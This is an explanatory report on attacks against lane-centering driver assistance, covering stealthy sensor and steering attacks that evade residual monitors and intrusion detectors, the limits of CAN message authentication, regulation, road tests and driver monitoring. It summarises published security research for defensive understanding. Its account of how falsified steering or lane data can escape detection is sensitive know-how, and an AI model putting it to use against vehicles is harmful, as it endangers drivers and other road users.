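For a drift y of 0.735 m at 30 m/s, with no correction by the driver or the controller, this gives:

| Curvature error | Compared with a 500 m bend | Steering wheel angle | Time until the car leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per metre | the same | 4.6° | 0.9 s |
| 0.0002 per metre | a tenth | 0.46° | 2.9 s |
| 0.00002 per metre | a hundredth | 0.05° | 9.0 s |

Because of the square root, an error a hundred times smaller takes only ten times as long to have the same effect. Any cap high enough to let the car take the bend also allows all three errors on a straight road.

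A rate limit has the same weakness, even one far stricter than openpilot's. The steering wheel has to turn at about 1.4 degrees per second for the car to enter that bend through a 100 m clothoid. At that rate, it reaches the 0.46 degrees in the second row after a third of a second.

Limits on torque, angle and rate therefore slow a lane departure but don't prevent it. This still helps, because the driver or a monitor has a far better chance of reacting in nine seconds than in 0.9 seconds. However, detecting the error itself requires knowing how much the car should be turning at that moment.

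### Comparing planned and actual curvature

Software can calculate the car's actual curvature by dividing its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, by its forward speed. Comparing the result with the planned curvature reveals a steering command altered after planning, but not a false desired path, because the car still turns as planned.

The check also has to be very sensitive, because at 30 m/s the critical curvature error of 0.00026 per metre changes the yaw rate by only 0.45 degrees per second. The threshold must be tight enough to catch this change, but ordinary steering errors of the same size must not trigger the check.

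*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines such a comparison with the time to a possible collision and signs of false lidar data to produce a risk score. When the score is high, the software blends a safer action into the command. The team tested it in the MetaDrive simulator on a self-taught driving network, with false steering or acceleration of up to half the full range for five seconds in every thirty. With the defence running, 34 per cent of these attacks still succeeded.

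A slow departure would be harder to catch because the score divides the curvature difference by the largest feasible curvature. If that maximum is the curvature of a turn with a 5 m radius, the critical error is about 0.1 per cent of it and would hardly change the score.

### Attacks that leave no trace in a residual

More general monitors predict what each sensor should read next and subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference, called the residual, is the same quantity that Dickmanns's Kalman filter used to correct its estimates. The monitor raises an alarm if the residual is too large compared with its normal scatter.

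Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026), in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, worked out when an attack can escape such a monitor. They used a bicycle model that includes tyre forces, unlike the purely geometric one in the first section. In simplified notation:

m (dv_y/dt + v r) = F_f + F_r

I dr/dt = a F_f − b F_r + M

The first line covers sideways motion and the second covers rotation. m is the car's mass, v its forward speed, v_y its sideways speed and r its yaw rate. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces of the front and rear tyres, which grow with the tyres' slip angle. a and b are the distances of the axles from the centre of gravity, I is the car's resistance to rotation, and M is any additional turning moment, for example from braking the wheels on one side.

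Eslami and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the controller receives exactly the readings it would receive without the attack. The residual then stays normal, so changing the detection threshold does not reveal the attack. They analysed three ways to achieve this.

In a replay attack, the attacker feeds the controller old readings from steady driving while the car does something else. The attacker needs no model of the car but must be able to record and replace sensor data. The attack stays hidden only as long as the old readings still fit the situation.

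A zero-dynamics attack changes only the steering command, so that the effects cancel out in the measured quantity. The attacker needs a precise model, and the possible harm depends on which sensors the monitor uses. If the monitor uses only yaw rate, the hidden motion dies away. If it uses only sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow when the rear tyres have lost enough grip. For the hatchback in the study, the rear tyres' cornering stiffness would have to fall by about 23 per cent. If the monitor uses both, no hidden motion is possible. A standard motion sensor measures both, so this defence may need no new hardware.

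A covert attack changes the command and removes the predicted effect of that change from the sensor readings. It needs the most access and a good model of the car, but it can hide almost any movement. In a detailed vehicle simulation, small differences remained because the attacker's simple model did not exactly match the simulated car.

Steering and tyre limits affect the three attacks differently. Clipping the command disrupts the exact cancellation that a zero-dynamics attack relies on, which makes the attack visible. Clipping doesn't change how replayed readings look, and a covert attacker who knows the limits can stay within them.

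Eslami and colleagues considered motion sensors but no camera. In a lane centering system, the camera would still show the car leaving its lane, unless the attacker had falsified the lane position too. The lane position is unusually hard to verify with motion sensors. A car half a metre from the middle of a straight lane turns and accelerates exactly like one in the middle, so these sensors cannot reveal a constant error in the measured position. They could only be used to track position by adding up the car's movements over time, and small measurement errors would accumulate in the total.

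ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, falsified the lateral offset in a simulated lane-keeping system. They assumed an attacker who had recorded normal network traffic but knew neither the vehicle model nor the detectors. The car moved up to 1.25 m off course and spent 9.21 seconds outside its lane. ud din and Ahmed had set seven monitors, including a residual monitor and five learned intrusion detectors, to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of normal readings. During the attack, none exceeded 2.4 per cent. Cruder attacks, such as random values or a frozen reading, set off alarms in 66 to 100 per cent of readings.

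The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and drove at 20 km/h, so the distances do not apply to a car on a motorway. The simulation also had no driver, and an attentive one would probably notice nine seconds outside the lane. A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might also detect that the rate was 2.4 per cent instead of 1. The main finding is that an attacker may need much less knowledge of the car than in the older theory.

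### Message authentication and intrusion detection

Message authentication is meant to block false values. The sender adds a short code calculated with a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. A classic CAN message carries only 64 bits of data, which leaves little room for this code. Serag and colleagues cite a recommendation from AUTOSAR, the carmakers' joint software standard, to use 24 of those bits for the code.

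A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million values. A device that guessed 100 times a second would get one message accepted roughly every two days. Because of the rate limit, one false steering message does nothing, and an attack lasting 2.5 seconds needs about 250 in a row. Even a short code therefore protects strongly against an outsider without the key. The code would also lock out openpilot, which depends on sending its own steering commands, unless the carmaker gave it a key.

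Authentication does not stop an attacker who controls a unit that already holds the key, because that unit's false messages carry valid codes. Where several units share one key, the attacker can also impersonate the others. Serag and colleagues found the same gap in the security extensions planned for two newer in-car networks.

Intrusion detection has similar blind spots. Some detectors check the timing of messages, and others identify each unit by small differences in its electrical signal. Both can detect a foreign sender, but not a legitimate unit that sends a false value at the right time. Detecting that requires checking whether the value is physically plausible given everything else the car is doing. Serag and colleagues conclude that a complete model for this check is still difficult to build and would be needed even if the network were perfectly secure.

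### UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks, including risks to cars already on the road, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car against them and test the protection. It must also take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, the rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

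An annex lists threats and countermeasures. It states that the car "shall" verify that messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment are authentic, but only that the manufacturer "should" consider measures to detect malicious messages on the CAN bus. None of the examples mentions misleading patterns on the road, although manufacturers must also assess other relevant risks.

The regulation sets no maximum for how far an attack may move a car. Much depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which usually follows the standard ISO/SAE 21434 and combines the harm an attack could do with how feasible it is. The resulting score can hide differences in how easily attacks are detected, as ud din and Ahmed point out. Their stealthy attack and four crude ones received the same maximum risk score, although the monitors easily caught the crude ones. They propose including the measured chance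 of detection in the score.

### Which safety functions prevent accidents

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm from adversarial patches a car's other safety functions and its driver can prevent, in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive and imitated the effect of patches by changing the network's output directly, so the results apply about equally well to an attacker inside the software.

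The first fault made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 m further away than it was. The second shifted the desired curvature by the equivalent of up to 10 degrees of steering while the car crossed the supposed patch. The third combined the two. If the 10 degrees refer to the steering wheel, the example car would leave a highway lane in about 0.8 seconds at the study's speed of 50 mph (80 km/h).

In all six scenarios, the car approached a slower vehicle. In four, that vehicle held its speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, a third car cut in, or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes. Each fault had 120 runs, with ten from each of two starting distances in every scenario.

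Chen and colleagues combined several interventions. The simulated driver braked or steered back 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem. A copy of the panda's checks blocked commands outside the permitted range. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) used either the falsified distance or data from an independent sensor. Finally, a learned model took over acceleration and steering when its output differed too much from openpilot's. They assumed that this model received correct sensor data.

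In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of runs that ended in a collision with the vehicle ahead. The second is the percentage in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

| Interventions | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 / 17.5 | 0 / 100 | 4.2 / 95.8 |
| Driver | 51.2 / 0.8 | 0 / 51.7 | 8.3 / 22.5 |
| Driver and command checks | 55.0 / 0 | 0 / 54.2 | 7.5 / 54.2 |
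| AEB with falsified distance | 80.8 / 0 | 0 / 60.0 | 6.7 / 67.5 |
| AEB with independent sensor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 59.2 | 0 / 58.3 |
| Driver, checks, AEB with falsified distance | 49.2 / 0 | 0 / 52.7 | 8.3 / 41.7 |
| Driver, checks, AEB with independent sensor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46.7 | 0 / 48.3 |
| Learned model | 1.7 / 65.8 | 0 / 60.0 | 0 / 76.9 |

Chen and colleagues report that the driver alone prevented 40 per cent of the accidents caused by false distance values. That figure does not match the 52 per cent of runs listed as accidents.

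Emergency braking prevented all the accidents caused by a falsified following distance when it had its own sensor, but only 19 per cent of them when it relied on the falsified distance. For steering faults, 47 per cent of the runs ended in an accident even with the best combination of safety measures.

AEB prevented about 40 per cent of the lane departures even though it does not steer. The car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, so the brakes stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered them. The command checks made no clear difference to the steering fault because the false commands stayed within the permitted range.

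The interventions sometimes interfered with each other. When both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of the accidents, but adding the checks and AEB lowered this to 50 to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain that AEB had priority and overrode the driver's steering. That cannot fully explain the drop, because the driver with the checks but no AEB prevented only 38 per cent. The learned model prevented nearly all the forward collisions caused by false distance values but steered the car out of its lane in two-thirds of the runs.

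Faster driver reactions helped most with steering. The driver prevented 78 per cent of the accidents from false curvature with a reaction time of 1 second, 48 per cent at 2.5 seconds and 40 per cent at 3.5. For false distance, the share prevented ranged only from 40 to 55 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the driver had prevented no steering hazards. Chen and colleagues' driver also responded to lane departure warnings and to the distance from the lane line, which is more realistic for a driver watching the road.

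The warnings may have worked better in this simulation than they would on the road, though. Only the curvature was false, so the lane lines remained correct and could trigger a warning. In Sato and colleagues' road trials, lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane lines as the steering.

openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The attack therefore did not cause every accident in the first row of the table. Slippery roads made steering faults harder to contain. With the driver, the checks and AEB using the falsified distance, the share of prevented accidents from false curvature was 47 per cent on a dry road and 46 per cent with half the grip. With a quarter of the grip, as on ice, it fell to 18 per cent.

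## 2019–2026: how deployed systems and their drivers perform on the road

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the outcome of steering faults depended heavily on the driver's reaction time. Lane centering often goes wrong without an attacker, so real drivers get plenty of practice at correcting it. It is harder to establish whether they would do so in time, since most road studies count mistakes without measuring how quickly drivers respond.

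### Track and road tests

For *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), the American motoring association AAA drove three cars along a closed lane with fresh asphalt and new paint. Each car made five runs at 45 mph. The driver rested their hands on the wheel but steered only if the system prompted them to. AAA measured the gap between the car's right side and the right lane line, and averaged it over each car's five runs.

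| Car | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| BMW X7 | 0.11 m | 0.41 m |
| Kia Telluride | 0.61 m | 0.94 m |
| Subaru Outback | 0.76 m | 1.16 m |

All three stayed in the lane, and AAA did not count the offsets as a fault. But the offsets matter for attacks because the usual criterion of 0.735 m is based on a car that starts in the middle of the lane. At 45 mph, a curvature error of 0.00026 per metre takes about 3.7 seconds to move a car that far. If the same error pushed the BMW to the right from its closest point to the line, the car would touch the line after 1.4 seconds.

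AAA also drove five cars about 4,000 miles on public highways and noted 521 events, 73 per cent of which involved lane keeping, or about one every 10 or 11 miles. Cadillac's Super Cruise had far fewer than the others, but the test drivers worried that it sometimes switched itself off with little or no warning.

AAA's newer *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) covers five 2024 models in heavy traffic on Los Angeles highways. Over 1,708 miles, the drivers recorded inadequate lane centering 151 times, or once every 11.3 miles, and had to intervene in 73 per cent of these cases. Some cars drove off-centre, while others steered out of the lane towards other vehicles. The rate is close to the one from 2020, but the traffic was too different for the two rates to show much about progress.

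Two of the five cars allowed the driver to let go of the wheel on roads that the manufacturer had mapped.

| Average distance between events | Hands-on systems (three cars) | Hands-off systems (two cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate lane centering | 8.4 miles | 22.9 miles |
| Driver intervened because of it | 11.3 miles | 34.4 miles |
| Lane centering or cruise control switched itself off | 21.7 miles | 68.8 miles |

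All five cars drove the same routes, so easier roads do not explain the gap. Maps may explain part of it, but with only two hands-off cars, the gap could also come from other differences between makes. These two cars prompted the driver to hold the wheel every 5.5 miles on average, often at worn lane markings or on fast bends. AAA warns that drivers who are watching the road can miss the icons and sounds that signal that the system has switched off. They may then believe the car is still steering.

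The average speed in this test was 21 mph. At that speed, the critical curvature error of 0.00026 per metre would take 8 seconds to move a car 0.735 m, compared with 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s. AAA's drivers therefore had much more time to correct a gentle steering error than drivers on an open motorway.

### Whether the lane display can be trusted

Many cars show on the dashboard whether they have found the lane lines. This display could warn drivers if it changed whenever detection became unreliable. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did, using a method called CANDID-LKA. Their study covers lane keeping assist, and the results do not separate brief corrections from continuous centering.

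Their data came from a collection of difficult drives, recorded with comma.ai's device behind the windscreen. After screening, they had 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) from 13 models by three manufacturers. For each second, they compared three signals:

- The lane status sent to the car's display, taken from the CAN bus.
- openpilot's confidence in the lane lines, which they counted as low below 0.5.
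- The driver's steering torque, which they counted as a strong response if it exceeded the vehicle's 95th percentile within three seconds.

None of these signals shows for certain whether a camera could see the markings. Yang and colleagues therefore treated poor visibility as a hidden state and estimated how often each signal reflected it. If π is the share of seconds with poor visibility, the probability that all three signals indicate trouble together is

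P = π Se₁Se₂Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

The sensitivity Se is the chance that a signal indicates trouble when visibility is poor, and the specificity Sp is the chance that it indicates no trouble when visibility is good. Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations, and the software searches for the values that best match how often each combination occurred.

The model assumes that the three signals err independently. The data cannot test this assumption, because the eight combinations of signals supply only seven independent frequencies and the model has seven unknowns to estimate. Yang and colleagues instead repeated the calculation with several fixed amounts of correlation between the display and openpilot. The display's estimated sensitivity fell from 47 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent.

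| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-visibility seconds shown as "not detected" | 46% | 44% | 79% | 47% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no "not detected" at all | 50% | 54% | 10% | 50% |
| Seconds per hour with "detected" on the display but low confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 | 216 |

An episode here is at least two consecutive seconds of low confidence. When the display did change during an episode, it usually changed immediately, so waiting longer would rarely have helped the driver. Honda's result comes from a single model and just over an hour of driving.

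The display also raised many false alarms. In the model, visibility is poor in 130 out of 1,000 seconds. The display showed "not detected" in 61 of those seconds and in about 139 of the other 870, so only 30 per cent of the warnings were justified. This gives drivers a reason to ignore them.

Worn paint affected makes differently. Hyundai's display showed "not detected" in 14 per cent of seconds on clear markings and 23 per cent on faded ones, while Toyota's figure fell from 31 per cent on clear markings to 21 per cent on faded ones. The vehicle model alone predicted the display's status almost as well as the vehicle model and all the driving conditions combined, so much of the variation probably comes from how each maker programs the display.

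### What happened while the display stayed silent

Yang and colleagues call a second of driving "silent" if the display showed "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low. In 78 per cent of these seconds the driver was steering, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. The other 22 per cent, 48 seconds per hour, are more worrying because the driver was leaving the steering to the system.

In the three seconds after a silent second, the car's sideways position varied by more than 50 cm in 46 per cent of cases. The figure was 6 per cent when the driver was also not steering but the display and openpilot agreed that the lane was visible. After adjusting for speed, bends and vehicle model, Yang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was about 60 per cent larger after a silent second.

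They did not measure lane departures. A car 50 cm off center in a US highway lane is still inside the lane, although the RAV4 from the patch study would be over the line in a 2.7 m local lane. Only 11 per cent of the silent seconds without driver steering occurred on highways, and the median speed was 36 km/h.

Both main findings depend heavily on openpilot's network. The hidden state almost coincides with low confidence in openpilot's output, so the 47 per cent mostly means that the factory display matched openpilot's low confidence less than half the time. If the factory camera could still detect the lines, the absence of a warning was correct.

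The car's sideways position also came from openpilot's lane lines, which are noisier when confidence is low. Yang and colleagues point out that the extra movement was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. That only partly rules out measurement noise, because openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too. They recommend that future work measure position independently, which would show how much of the movement was real.

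Even a display that accurately showed whether the software had found a lane line would offer little protection against false ones, because the software detects an effective false line with high confidence.

### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers in AAA's 2025 study recorded whether they intervened in each event, but not how long they took to do so. They were also told to stay alert, so they are a poor guide to how people drive on a long commute. Yang and colleagues looked for strong steering inputs within three seconds of a "detected" or "not detected" display and found that these inputs were associated with bends in the road. After accounting for the bends, they found that drivers were no more likely to steer hard after a "not detected" display than after a "detected" one.

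The 2.5 seconds in attack research come from a handbook figure for braking, not from drivers whose lane centering had just failed. The choice matters because the drift grows with the square of time. With a curvature error of 0.00026 per metre at 30 m/s and no correction by the controller:

| Time until the driver corrects | Sideways drift |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.12 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.73 m |
| 5 s | 2.9 m |

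A driver who feels the wheel turn and reacts in a second would hardly notice this attack, while one who looks up after five seconds would have drifted most of a lane width. Slow responses were common in the simulator study that Sato and colleagues cite. A reaction time of 2.5 seconds may be too long for alert drivers with their hands on the wheel and is probably too short for distracted ones, and an average doesn't show how many of each are on the road.

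### Monitoring the driver

The torque sensor in most cars with hands-on lane centering cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road. A camera aimed at the driver's face can, but it provides less information about how quickly the driver could grip the wheel and correct the steering.

In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rated these safeguards in 14 systems. Only one, on a Lexus sold in small numbers, earned an "acceptable" rating, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). None met all the driver-monitoring requirements. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes some of the gaps. Ford's systems warned at once when the testers covered the driver's face or the camera, but did not detect when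 the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's did not react to a covered face or camera, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver camera.

In 2026, Ford recalled more than 1,000 Lincoln Nautilus cars from the 2019 model year for a second time because their lane centering did not detect when the driver's hands had been off the wheel for a period of time. Dealers should have fixed this in 2019. Both remedies depend on correctly updating the power steering software.

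European rules increasingly require cars to monitor drivers' attention itself. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that every new car sold in the EU since July 2026 must have a system that warns distracted drivers. The rule applies whether or not the car has lane centering.

UN Regulation 171, which requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, entered into force on 22 September 2024. UNECE (2024) wrote it to cover systems that exceed the limits of UN Regulation 79. Amendments included in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) have been in force since 26 September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules, they allow approval of systems that omit requests to hold the wheel and systems that start manoeuvres themselves.

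A second set of amendments was under formal review in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists stricter monitoring of disengaged drivers, new reporting duties for manufacturers, and system-initiated manoeuvres outside highways. According to the minutes of the UN working party that adopted the draft, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because more hands-off driving could bring these systems too close to ones that drive themselves.

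A driver with both hands in their lap cannot feel the wheel turn and needs time to reach it, so monitoring the driver's eyes does not fully replace keeping hands on the wheel as a safeguard against steering faults.

### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), studies of Nissan and BMW cars showed clear safety benefits from automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, but no convincing extra benefit from adding lane centering to adaptive cruise control.

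Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes in 17 US states. Nissan Rogues with both partial automation and lane departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane departure crashes than cars with neither, but partial automation may not explain the reduction. It was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, as on fast ones. The equipped cars were also more likely to have good headlights, and the reduction was largest in the dark. For BMWs, there was no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

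These studies cannot show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a newer insurance study of Mazdas up to the 2023 model year. Cars with the largest package of assistance features had 39 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. That package included lane departure prevention and adaptive cruise control but no lane centering, so the study does not show whether newer lane centering systems do better.

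Any benefit is also limited, because most drivers use these systems on roads that are already fairly safe. According to AAA's 2020 report, the systems could prevent at most 17 per cent of US road deaths, even if every car on the interstates had one that prevented all deaths there.

### The investigation of comma.ai

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 30,000 comma.ai devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers five crashes, two of them fatal, with three deaths and 11 injuries in total. In each crash, the car struck a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. NHTSA suspects that openpilot may not have detected these vehicles or responded to them adequately.

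The investigation therefore concerns braking for vehicles ahead, not steering, and is preliminary. Some of the cars, including at least one in a fatal crash, may have been running modified software, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

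Systems installed by carmakers also have trouble with stopped vehicles. AAA tested three cars on a track in 2020. Approaching at 30 mph, they hit a dummy vehicle parked halfway into the lane in six of nine runs. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Fords with the hands-off BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways.

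These crashes show that driver supervision can fail, because in every case neither the system nor the driver prevented the collision. A stationary vehicle on a straight highway is usually visible for longer than 2.5 seconds, so some drivers may miss even hazards that give them more time than a steering attack would. The crashes don't show how well lane centering resists false markings.

NHTSA's investigation of the VinFast VF8 is a closer parallel to a steering attack. It began after 14 complaints about the car's lane keeping assist, although the complaints describe a faulty product rather than tampering.

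### Malicious attacks on public roads

Researchers carried out all the published attacks on lane centering, from Tencent's stickers to the canopy with slots, in simulators, on models or with cars under their own control. The NHTSA and NTSB investigations above concern collisions with vehicles ahead. Neither the research nor the investigations include a confirmed case of somebody deliberately steering a stranger's car out of its lane by misleading its lane centering.

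This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because such an attack could easily pass for an ordinary accident. Lane centering makes mistakes every few miles in heavy traffic, and an attacker could remove a projector or a sticker before anyone examined the road. The car's records might show only that the software had detected a lane line and followed it.

Manufacturers may also hear of crashes too late to look for such traces. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called a month after it happened. By then, traffic and weather could have removed any traces from the road.
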